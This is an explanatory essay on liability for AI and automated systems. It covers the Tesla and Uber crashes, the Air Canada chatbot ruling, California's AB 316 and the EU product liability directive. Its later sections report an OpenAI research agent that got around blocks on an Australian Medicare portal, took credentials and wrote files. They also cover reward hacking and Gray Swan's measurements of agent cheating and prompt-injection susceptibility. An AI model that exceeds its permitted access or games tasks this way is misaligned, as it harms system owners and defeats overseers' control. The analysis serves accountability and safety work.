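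A duty to explain can also apply when nobody is to blame. If a learning system someday kills a person in a way no one could have foreseen, its maker can still be required to preserve the records, hand them over and help investigators understand them. This would help prevent further deaths, though it would not satisfy everyone who wants somebody punished.

### What designers can do

Designers who rely on a person to supervise a machine have to check that the person is doing it. Uber had a camera pointing at Vasquez, but nobody was monitoring it. After the crash, Uber put a second employee back in each car and installed a system that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. Tesla's system measured McGee's attention by his hands on the wheel, and he kept one hand there while he felt around for his phone. A camera that tracked his eyes would have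 measured whether he was watching the road. If a car locks a driver out of its automated driving features for inattention, the lockout also has to last longer than it takes to shift into Park and back.

Even with monitoring, a designer should assume that someone who has been sitting idle needs several seconds and a clear warning to take over. If a hazard allows less time than that, the machine has to deal with it alone, and a car that can't do so should drive more slowly. Uber's later tests were on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph.

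The machine should also keep a record of what it detected, how it classified each object, what it planned and what the person did. Investigators need to be able to read that record without relying on the maker's goodwill. Where possible, the record should also show why the machine acted as it did. Autopilot shut itself off 1.65 seconds before the Key Largo crash, and the car recorded no cause.

Limits on where a system may operate work better in software than in a manual. Uber's system would start only on roads the company had already mapped, though this didn't help Herzberg because the software couldn't handle what people did on those roads. Tesla's car limited Autopilot to 45 mph away from highways, so it could evidently detect the type of road and could presumably have kept the steering feature off there. Tesla objects that such limits weren't standard in 2019, and that holding makers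 liable for new safety features will discourage them from offering any. Some drivers would certainly lose a feature that they use carefully. But such a limit avoids the much harder design problem of whether a car should ever brake while the driver is pressing the accelerator. That problem is harder because drivers need to be able to overrule the car when it is wrong, and a car that could overrule them would have to be right far more often than they are.

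## Air Canada's chatbot and the laws that treat software as a product

Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot, whereas Uber and Tesla did not try to blame their cars for deaths. The Air Canada dispute was over a few hundred dollars, and a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided it in February 2024. California has since barred defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm on its own, and the European Union has rewritten its law on defective products to cover software.

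### What the chatbot told Jake Moffatt

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot there about bereavement fares, cheaper tickets for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot answered that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip.

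Moffatt bought tickets there and back for about C$1,640. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction within a week, but the airline refused it. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still didn't pay the difference.

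At the tribunal, Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that this in effect made the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called the argument remarkable. The phrase is Rivers's reading of the argument, and the airline may never have put it so boldly.

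Rivers held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the right answer. Rivers replied that Air Canada hadn't explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

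The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, and with interest and fees Air Canada had to pay C$812.02. (The decision contains two C$10 slips in addition, without which the damages would have been C$670.88.)

Rivers treated the chatbot as a tool by calling it part of a website. But Air Canada would probably have lost even if Rivers had compared the chatbot to an employee, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work. The airline's argument also applied to human staff, so accepting it would have excused the airline even if a clerk had given the same bad advice. The case is therefore good evidence that a company is responsible for a chatbot it deploys, but weaker evidence that this responsibility depends on treating the chatbot as a tool.

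Moffatt also had to show that Air Canada had been careless, because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Rivers found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but Rivers had little evidence to consider because Air Canada gave no information about what kind of chatbot it was. A company that could show it had tested its chatbot thoroughly might win a similar case, and the customer would then bear the loss.

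The decision's influence has limits. Business Law Today notes that it isn't a court decision. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on people's liability for "pre-programmed automated tools".

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's law, AB 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, they may not argue that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The state Assembly gave the bill its final approval by 78 votes to 0 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025).

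Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the law, had more serious harms in mind than a wrong airfare. Her *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) refers to cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide. The law firm Baker Botts writes that some AI developers had already tried the defence that the law removes, and it calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

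The law is narrow because it removes one defence without creating a new right to compensation. The California Legislature (2025) noted in its analysis of the bill that people in the state were already responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. An injured person must still prove a claim under that rule or another. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the fault of other people or companies.

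For example, a landlord might let a software agent run the heating in a block of flats. On a freezing night the agent turns the heating off to save money, and an elderly tenant falls ill. The landlord can't avoid liability by showing that nobody told the agent to do this. But the landlord can argue that something else made the tenant ill, that no reasonable landlord could have foreseen the agent's behaviour, or that the developer was at fault. A carmaker in California could likewise still argue, as Tesla did in Florida, that the driver alone caused a crash.

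The foreseeability defence leaves defendants the most room. "The agent did it by itself" and "nobody could have known that the agent would do it" often describe the same event, and a defendant's lawyer can now use the second description instead of the first. Whether that works depends on how specifically courts define the failure that had to be foreseeable. Like Uber, the landlord could have foreseen this kind of failure but not exactly when or how it would happen. AB 316 will make it much harder for companies to use a machine's autonomy as an excuse if courts ask only whether the kind of failure was foreseeable. But if they ask about the exact failure, the foreseeability defence will recreate Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap.

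### Software as a product in the EU

Europe's rules on defective products avoid some of this difficulty because they don't require anyone to have been careless. A maker has to compensate people whom its defective product injures, even if its engineers did everything they reasonably could. The old rules dated from 1985, and it was unclear how far they covered software. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces them for products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. (The date was a day later until a correction in May 2026.)

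The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) expands the definition of a product to include software. According to its preamble, this applies whether the software is stored on a device or runs in the cloud. The developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. The rules don't cover information, such as the contents of an e-book. They also exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its robot is liable for defects in it.

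A digital service counts as a component if the product needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. Moxie's servers would presumably have met this test, since the robot couldn't talk without them. The children's parents would still have gained nothing, because the directive doesn't entitle buyers to compensation for the loss of the defective product itself or oblige manufacturers to keep supplying updates.

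The directive lets people claim compensation for death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and for damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. They can also claim for lost or corrupted data, unless they use the data for work. The directive doesn't cover a purely financial loss, a breach of privacy or discrimination. Moffatt could not have used it against Air Canada, because the chatbot caused only a financial loss.

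### Learning and updates after sale

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under the old rules, a maker could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product left its hands. That is reasonable for a hammer, which can leave the factory sound and then rust in its owner's shed.

The new directive keeps this defence but removes it where the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or a lack of necessary safety updates, if these are within the maker's control. A maker keeps control of a product for as long as the maker can send updates to it. When the German government introduced its bill to apply the directive, it justified this change by saying that makers who can still alter a product can also still prevent defects in it, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erste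 Lesung zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

Courts must also consider how a product's ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, which guides courts but isn't binding by itself, a maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. Matthias saw such unpredictability as a reason not to blame makers, but under the directive it is a reason to make them pay, whether or not they deserve blame.

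Makers can't protect themselves with a long list of warnings either. According to the preamble, they should allow for predictable misuse, including by people who lose concentration while using a machine, as the drivers in Tempe and Key Largo did.

### Evidence, presumptions and defences

The injured person must still prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. This is easy when a hammer's head flies off, because anyone can examine the hammer, but the maker of a learned system holds most of the evidence about it.

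The directive therefore lets people ask a court to order the maker to disclose evidence once they have shown that their claim is plausible. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form, which should discourage companies from overwhelming claimants with raw data.

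Courts must presume that a product is defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. This includes rules that require a product to keep a log of its operation.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The preamble gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes.

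If the product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court also presumes a defect, or its link to the harm, if the injured person shows that it is likely. Many national courts normally require a high degree of probability, so an expert's estimate of a 70 percent chance of a defect might not satisfy them, but it should meet this lower standard. In a case about AI, the injured person doesn't have to explain how the system works, or why its workings make the case hard to prove.

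The defendant can rebut all these presumptions. It can also escape liability by showing that it never put the product on the market, or that the defect resulted from obeying the law. Under the development risk defence, it can show that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while it controlled the product.

That defence could leave some victims of learning machines with nothing, depending on what counts as the defect. It could be the particular behaviour a robot learned, which perhaps nobody could have discovered in advance, or the fact that the maker let the robot learn such behaviour without limits, a danger engineers already know about. The second reading seems better, because the first would excuse makers for much of the unexpected behaviour that, according to the preamble, they should answer for. But Eversheds Sutherland's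 *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) describes the test as specific to the product and the defect in question, and makers can use that to argue for the first reading.

### National laws and the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

An EU directive requires member states to change their own laws by 9 December 2026. Until a state does so, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive in a claim against a private company.

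By late summer, three of the 27 EU member states, Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia, had finished transposing the directive into national law, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve more had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany published its new act on 27 October, bringing the total to at least four. Eversheds Sutherland warned in November that many states would probably be late. Sweden's bill would take effect only on 1 January 2027, according to the Swedish parliament's notice *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026). Ireland's government had promised to meet the deadline but had published no draft by 4 December, according to Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

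The directive is meant to produce the same protection in every member state, but some differences will remain. Finland doesn't allow the development risk defence, and the directive permits that exclusion. Finland and Sweden have drafted a lower threshold for the presumption in complex cases, but Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits this.

In Germany the main dispute was over evidence. At a parliamentary hearing in April, the chambers of industry and commerce wanted more protection for trade secrets and warned that the bill could make products more expensive. The federation of consumer organisations wanted people to have a right to a company's evidence before they sued, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Novelle des Produkthaftungsrechts unterschiedlich bewertet* (2026). The law professor Gerhard Wagner saw little need for this, because the prospect of disclosure in court would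 already push companies to share evidence early. He also doubted that Germany had the power to require evidence from third parties, but Parliament kept that requirement. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that German courts will be able to order suppliers and software providers to disclose evidence even when they are not being sued. This should help in AI cases, where the firm that trained a model may not be the firm whose name is on the robot. But a third party can refuse to reveal its trade secrets, and its refusal creates no presumption of a defect.

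Britain may follow the EU. In October its Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed treating software and AI systems as products. Its final report is due in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people prove claims based on fault, such as a company's careless use of an AI system. It would have complemented the product rules, which deal mainly with makers. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025, during what Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, calls a "soul-searching exercise" about over-regulation.

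The withdrawal leaves many claims against deployers to national law. Moffatt didn't need a special law, because a screenshot of the chatbot's answer showed the mistake. A job applicant whom a company's software unfairly rejects would have a much harder time, since the product rules don't cover discrimination and the applicant may never find out how the software ranked people. If a company's software agent deletes another business's records, that business can't use the product rules either, because only human beings can claim under them.

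### A home robot that injures a visitor

In January 2027 a Korean company starts selling a wheeled household robot in Germany through a German importer. A Dutch firm supplies the navigation software. In June the Korean company sends out an update that doubles the robot's speed indoors. A week later one of the robots knocks over a visitor at a corner, breaking her wrist and her phone.

| Party | Can the visitor sue? |
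|---|---|
| Robot's maker | Yes, for the whole robot, including its software |
| Navigation firm | Yes, if its software was defective and made the robot defective |
| Importer | Yes, because the maker is outside the EU |
| Shop | Only if nobody can identify a liable company in the EU, and the shop fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month |
| Robot's owner | Not under the product rules, but possibly under ordinary German law if the owner was careless |
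| Robot | No |

If several of these companies are liable, the visitor can collect the full amount from any one of them. If she lost €20,000, she could collect all of it from the importer, which could then try to recover the money from the Korean maker. She can claim for medical bills and lost income, for her phone unless she used it only for work, and for pain and suffering as far as national law allows. The owner can't use these rules to claim for damage to the robot.

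She begins with her hospital records and the owner's statement that the robot became faster after the update, which should make her claim plausible enough for the court to order disclosure. She might ask for the robot's log, the maker's tests of the update and reports of similar accidents. If the maker doesn't hand them over, the court presumes that the robot was defective.

Suppose the log shows that the robot detected her 0.6 metres away and braked as hard as it could, at 0.5 metres per second squared. A robot moving at speed *v* and braking at a constant rate *a* needs a distance of

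*d* = *v*² / 2*a*

Before the update it moved at 0.5 metres a second, and afterwards at 1 metre a second.

old version: 0.5² / (2 × 0.5) = 0.25 metres  
new version: 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1 metre

Doubling the speed quadrupled the stopping distance. The old version would have stopped in time, but the new one was still moving at about 0.6 metres a second when it hit her. This is good evidence that the update caused the accident. It is also good evidence of a defect, because people can reasonably expect a household robot to stop for someone coming round a corner.

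The maker can't argue that the robot was safe in January, because the maker controlled the update. The visitor's award wouldn't be reduced if the owner had ignored a warning to keep guests out of the robot's way, though she might also have a claim against the owner. The court could reduce her award if she was partly at fault, for example because she deliberately jumped in front of the robot.

The case would be harder if there had been no update and the robot had learned to cut corners from weeks of moving around the house. The log might record what the robot did but not why. The visitor could argue that proof was excessively difficult and try to show that a defect was likely. The maker couldn't escape liability by saying the robot had taught itself. It might try the development risk defence, which German law allows but Finnish law doesn't. But it would have to prove that nobody could have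 discovered the defect, and a robot that learns new routes can obviously learn bad ones.

If the owner had bought the robot in October 2026, the old rules would normally apply. But a substantial update can bring an older product under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) points out. Where safety law sets no other test, an update is substantial if it creates or increases a danger and changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that wasn't foreseen in the original risk assessment. Doubling the speed might qualify, but a small repair wouldn't. Substantial changes that a system makes to itself by learning also count.

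In California the visitor would have fewer advantages. AB 316 would stop the maker from arguing that the robot had acted autonomously, but it wouldn't give her a right to see the maker's evidence or a presumption that the robot was defective. She would have to rely on the state's existing rules for both.

### Liability that follows control

None of these cases or laws treats the machine as responsible or makes it a legal person that somebody could sue, so Bryson's premise about fault still holds. The directive strengthens the premise in one way, because the maker has to pay for a defect even when nobody can trace it to a particular decision.

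The hammer comparison works less well for what happens at the sale. Someone who buys a hammer takes complete control of it, and any later change comes from wear or from the buyer's own actions. With a robot, the buyer shares control with a company that can still alter it after the sale. The directive keeps the maker liable for as long as it has that control. This is fairer than treating every robot as finished when it leaves the factory, because an owner who can't inspect or change the software is in a poor position to prevent a bad update.

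Those who control a robot may still not be liable under the directive for the injuries it causes. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after a product goes on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear, and an ordinary update doesn't restart the period. A company could therefore still be updating a robot in its eleventh year without being liable under the directive for a new injury. A care home that overworks its robots, or a shop that leaves one running in a crowd, may have more control over the danger than the maker does, and in such cases the injured person has to rely on national law.

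The rules could also give makers a reason to sell robots they cannot update, since their control would then end at the sale. This would make robots less safe if known faults went unrepaired. It might not protect the makers either, because a connected robot that cannot receive security updates could count as defective from the start.

A maker that does keep control should treat each update as a new product. It can test the update in realistic homes, send it to a few robots first and keep the previous version ready in case something goes wrong. Matheson advises businesses to establish who can change each safety-critical digital part, who reviews its performance and who decides when to fix it. For a robot that learns, the maker also has to decide what it may learn without approval. Learning where the furniture stands is useful and fairly safe, but the robot shouldn't be able to learn to exceed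 a speed limit or ignore a rule about stopping for people.

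## The Medicare portal breach: an agent that exceeded its task

On 18 June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government website. OpenAI had given it a research question and had not told it to break into anything. When the site blocked some of its requests, the model found another way to reach the data.

### A question about skin medicines

OpenAI trains and tests its models on research questions that users might ask. In this case, it asked a model about government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the state of Victoria. The model was supposed to answer from published statistics, according to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). It had trouble finding the figure on the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website with data on Australia's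 national health insurance scheme. It then gained non-public access and searched the site's internal files and source code for the figure.

The model ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files to the server. But the defence minister, Richard Marles, told reporters that the site held only aggregate figures, with no one's medical history or bank details (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records.

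The company also listed three other bodies whose sites its models had used in ways it hadn't intended:

- From the New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research, a model obtained configuration data and logs, but no individual crime records.
- From the Victorian Department of Health, agents obtained configuration data and aggregate survey results. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of this the department meant to be accessible.
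- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents tried to get past access controls and failed. What they did download appears to have been public.

These incidents are less serious than the Medicare one, and the last is better described as an attempted breach. By October OpenAI had confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

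### Eighty-four days before anyone told the government

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the Medicare portal |
| July | OpenAI agents breach Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI starts reviewing its agents' earlier activity |
| 11 August | The review finds the Medicare breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
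| 15 September | Services Australia tells the national cyber security centre |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces the breach |
| 28 September | OpenAI apologises |

Most of these dates come from the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. They show that OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach, then knew about it for another 30 days without telling Australia.

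OpenAI said it spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Marles in early September and didn't mention the breach. LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that Altman hadn't known about it, although others in the company had.

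The government was slow too. Its own systems never detected the intrusion, and Kwon agreed at the inquiry that it "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Staff checked the mailbox only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), but that doesn't explain the five days it took to alert the cyber security centre.

Albanese called the breach "obviously unacceptable", complained to Altman about the delay and the use of a public mailbox, and set up a taskforce. In November he said the breach's direct effects had been minor but that a similar incident elsewhere could be more serious. That assessment is fair, because a model that gets around blocks to find a health statistic does little damage, but the same behaviour on a hospital's prescribing system could hurt patients.

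### Misuse, malfunction and overreach

Albanese said the agent "didn't accept no for an answer", and Marles said it had "scaled the fence". Both phrases suggest a stubborn trespasser, which is the kind of language Richards and Smart warned lawmakers about. But neither man blamed the agent, and both demanded an explanation from OpenAI, as they should under the tool argument. The kind of fault they wanted OpenAI to answer for is less clear.

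Tools usually cause harm through misuse or malfunction. In misuse, someone uses the tool for a bad purpose, as when a burglar breaks a window with a hammer or tells a software agent to steal passwords. In malfunction, the tool fails to work as intended, as when a bug makes a program delete the files it was meant to copy. The user is normally at fault for misuse and the maker for malfunction. The Medicare breach is an example of what might be called overreach, in which a machine pursues an assigned goal by means nobody told it to use.

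The agent's overreach is hard to blame on the operator, because the instruction was harmless. OpenAI's researchers asked about spending on skin medicines and didn't request non-public data. The overreach is also unlike a broken part. Developers train agents to look for another route when one fails, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle is of little use for research. In this case, that persistence led the agent somewhere it had no right to be. Developers can't simply remove the persistence, as an inspector would remove a cracked hammer from a shelf, without making the agent worse at its job.

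The breach can reasonably be called a malfunction, because OpenAI wanted a model that used only public information and this one did not meet that specification. But ordinary testing is designed to catch products that fail at their task, and this agent, despite breaking in, would have passed a test that checked only whether it found the right figure. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes this point in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, where she calls for tests of the methods agents use as well as their results.

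OpenAI also chose to run an experimental model without the full set of safeguards in its public products, and to connect it to the live internet. It had good reason to expect this general kind of trouble. In 2016, its researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it with points, an experiment that the Australian minister Andrew Charlton recalled in a speech on AI safety. The program learned to circle around hitting targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

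So the breach isn't a responsibility gap. Nobody at OpenAI chose the intrusion, but people there chose the conditions that made it possible.

### Straying cattle

The law has long dealt with property and helpers that act by themselves, and animals are the oldest example. Under the traditional common law, the owner of cattle that strayed onto a neighbour's land paid for the damage even if the fence had been sound. The keeper of a tiger paid for any injury it caused, however strong the cage. Someone injured by a dog generally had to show that the keeper knew that particular dog was dangerous. Many places have since changed these rules by statute, and several Australian states now rely on ordinary negligence instead, but none of these rules depends on what the animal intended.

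The cattle rule would make OpenAI pay for the breach without any proof of carelessness. Under the dog rule, Services Australia would have to show that OpenAI already knew in June that its models were inclined to get past blocks. The Hugging Face breach could not help show this because it happened a month later, but it would make such knowledge much easier to prove in a case over any breach after July.

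The comparison understates what OpenAI did, though. A cow wanders into a field because it is hungry, and its owner gains nothing from it. The agent was doing a task for OpenAI, and its habits came from OpenAI's training.

### A bus driver who broke the rules

An employer's liability fits the errand better. An employer pays for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful, and may have to pay even for conduct it had expressly forbidden. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus Company*, an English case from 1862, a driver blocked a rival's bus and caused an accident, although his printed instructions forbade obstructing other buses. The company was liable because the driver had been doing its business, though by a forbidden method. It would not have been liable if he had gone off on what another judge had called "a frolic of his own".

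OpenAI stressed in its statement that the agent's activity inside the portal was "all still with the objective of trying to find the information". The company presumably meant to reassure people that the agent had no hostile purpose. If an employer said this about an employee, it would be a damaging admission, because it places the intrusion within the employee's job.

An Australian court couldn't simply apply this rule to software, because the rule makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee has committed, and a program can't commit a legal wrong. In *Bird v DP* (2024), a case about a priest and his diocese, Australia's High Court also refused to extend this liability beyond true employees. Usback (2025) explains in *When Machines Malpractice* that, under the existing rule, Australian hospitals remain liable for negligent staff whose decisions an AI has influenced. She argues that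 if an AI acts independently, liability has to rest with the hospital that deploys it or the clinicians who supervise it.

### Ayres and Balkin's risky agents

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin treat a program as an agent without requiring that the agent itself have done wrong. Many legal rules depend on what somebody intended or knew, so if programs have no intentions, a company could escape those rules by using programs in place of people. Ayres and Balkin therefore want the law to use objective standards. A court would ask whether conduct was reasonable, or would treat foreseeable results as though somebody had intended them. The people and companies that design and use the program would be responsible for failures to meet these standards, and replacing a person with a program wouldn't lower the standard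 of care.

Applying this to the breach means imagining that OpenAI had sent a human research assistant to find the same figure. A reasonable assistant who met repeated blocks would have stopped, asked for help or written to the agency. One who read internal files instead would have behaved unreasonably, so OpenAI would have to pay. Services Australia wouldn't need to prove what went on inside the model. It could also argue that OpenAI's own precautions were inadequate.

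This seems the best of the three models for overreach, because it judges the method the agent chose without requiring that a person chose it. Its weak point is the word "reasonable". Programs make mistakes no person would make and avoid others that people often make, so a human assistant won't always be a useful comparison. And if a court looked only at OpenAI's precautions and found them adequate, the victim would bear the loss, which wouldn't happen under the cattle rule.

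OpenAI would have to pay under all three models, because it was the maker, deployer and operator. If a customer had given a publicly available OpenAI agent the same task, who had to pay would depend on which model applied.

| Model | What the agency must show | Who pays for the June breach | Who pays if a customer set the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straying cattle | The agent got in and did damage | OpenAI | Whoever counts as its keeper, probably OpenAI if the agent runs on its servers |
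| Dangerous dog | Its keeper knew it tended to do this | OpenAI, if it knew by June | The keeper, if it knew |
| Employee | The agent was doing its assigned work | OpenAI | The customer, unless the agent counts as OpenAI's worker on loan |
| Risky agent | The conduct or the precautions were unreasonable | OpenAI | The customer, OpenAI or both, depending on whose care fell short |

The employee model is harshest on the customer, who asked an innocent question and had no say in how the agent was trained. English courts faced a similar problem when a harbour authority hired out a crane with its driver, and they held the authority liable because it still controlled how the driver worked. By that reasoning, OpenAI should usually pay for harm caused by an agent it hires out.

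The compensation would probably be modest. No patient lost anything, so most of it would go towards investigating the breach and replacing the portal. 24-ore's *Australia forcon mbikëqyrjen e inteligjencës artificiale pas shkeljes së faqes qeveritare* reports that the government has switched the portal off for good and is moving the public data elsewhere. OpenAI could also argue for a reduction if Services Australia's own security had been careless. California's ban on blaming an AI's autonomy would make no difference, since OpenAI never used that excuse. Product law would be little help either, because OpenAI had never put this model on the market.

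### No prosecution, and a proposed new offence

Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, told Reuters that governments should enforce existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones about AI. But Australia's federal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) describes the company's access as "not authorised", but apparently nobody there intended it. Ayres and Balkin wrote about this kind of difficulty, in which a law requires intent and no person had it.

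The Australian Federal Police said in November that it had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The lack of an investigation doesn't mean OpenAI acted lawfully. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had escaped charges because it hadn't technically broken the law, he didn't answer directly.

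On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its rapid review. One is to consider reforming the criminal law, and the review suggested an offence of "failure to prevent". A company would be guilty if a model it had developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. This would extend Ayres and Balkin's approach to criminal law, since the prosecution would have to prove poor precautions rather than a guilty mind. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His comparison with a gun still treats the AI as a tool, but one whose owner must take more care than the owner of a hammer.

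The government also plans to create a regulator for "frontier" AI companies, those with the most advanced models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the duties the regulator would enforce: maintaining security controls, managing serious risks, publishing safety frameworks, letting outsiders evaluate models and notifying the government rapidly of incidents. The government hasn't yet defined "rapidly", "incident" or "frontier AI company", and it doesn't expect to introduce a bill until 2027.

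### Gray Swan's tests and the question of defect

If a customer's agent did something like this, the customer or the victim might argue that the model itself was defective because safer ones were available. Tests from December 2026 offer some evidence. The security company Gray Swan used 25 scenarios to measure how often AI agents cheat, meaning that they exploit a loophole to score well without doing the task.

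| Model | Cheating rate | Chance of cheating at least once in ten opportunities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Over 99.9% |

The rates come from iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, where *p* is the cheating rate, and assumes that each opportunity is independent. With 100 opportunities, even the best model would have a 55 percent chance of cheating at least once. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports Gray Swan's view that the target rate should be very close to zero because agents meet such opportunities many times a day.

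In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and leaving out that alternative made the product unreasonably dangerous. A cheating rate of 62.8 percent, when a competitor has achieved 0.8 percent, looks like strong evidence that a safer design was possible. Such a result also gives the maker notice of the risk, so a company that keeps selling the same model will find it hard to say that it couldn't have foreseen cheating.

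A gap in scores doesn't prove a defect by itself. Under the EU's new directive, a product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, and Australian law has a similar rule for safer goods that appear later. A company also can't copy a competitor's model, because the training methods are secret, and that model may cost more to run. A comparison between two models with similar abilities and prices, or between two versions from the same maker, would be much stronger.

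The ranking also changes with the type of danger. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads, two of Google's Gemini 4 models did best. Attackers compromised one of them 2.3 percent of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3 percent for a model from Nvidia. A court would have to ask which model was safer against the harm that occurred.

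Cheating, in the sense of pretending to have done a task, may be the wrong thing to measure for a case like the Medicare breach, because OpenAI's agent was trying hard to find the real figure. A model could have a cheating rate near zero and still access systems it shouldn't while looking for a correct answer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a more relevant definition, under which a model cheats if it goes outside the scope of its task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute treats its results as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads each model's actions can miss cases.

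OpenAI's response to the June breach is the best evidence that a safer design was possible. The company cut off live internet access in these research environments and gave its models stored copies of web pages instead. A model that can read only a copy of a government website can't break into the real one, however persistent it is. This precaution didn't require new training methods to make models better behaved, so it is reasonable to ask why OpenAI hadn't taken it before June.

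### Permissions, logs and notice

Limiting an agent to stored pages is one way to narrow its permissions. Designers should give an agent access only to what its task needs, and a question about published statistics requires only reading public pages. However, stored copies go out of date, and an agent that books travel or pays bills has to use live services. Deployers can limit which sites such an agent uses and how much it spends, and can make it stop and ask when a site refuses a request. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) advises businesses to require approval for consequential actions by agents and to keep records of what agents do. Approval requests should be rare enough that people read them.

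OpenAI had records, since it found in August what its model had done in June, but nobody had looked at them in time. Uber similarly had a camera pointed at its test driver, but nobody was watching it. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to have AI models search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and urgently called in staff. Using logs this way is much better because it gives someone a chance to stop an agent before it gets any further.

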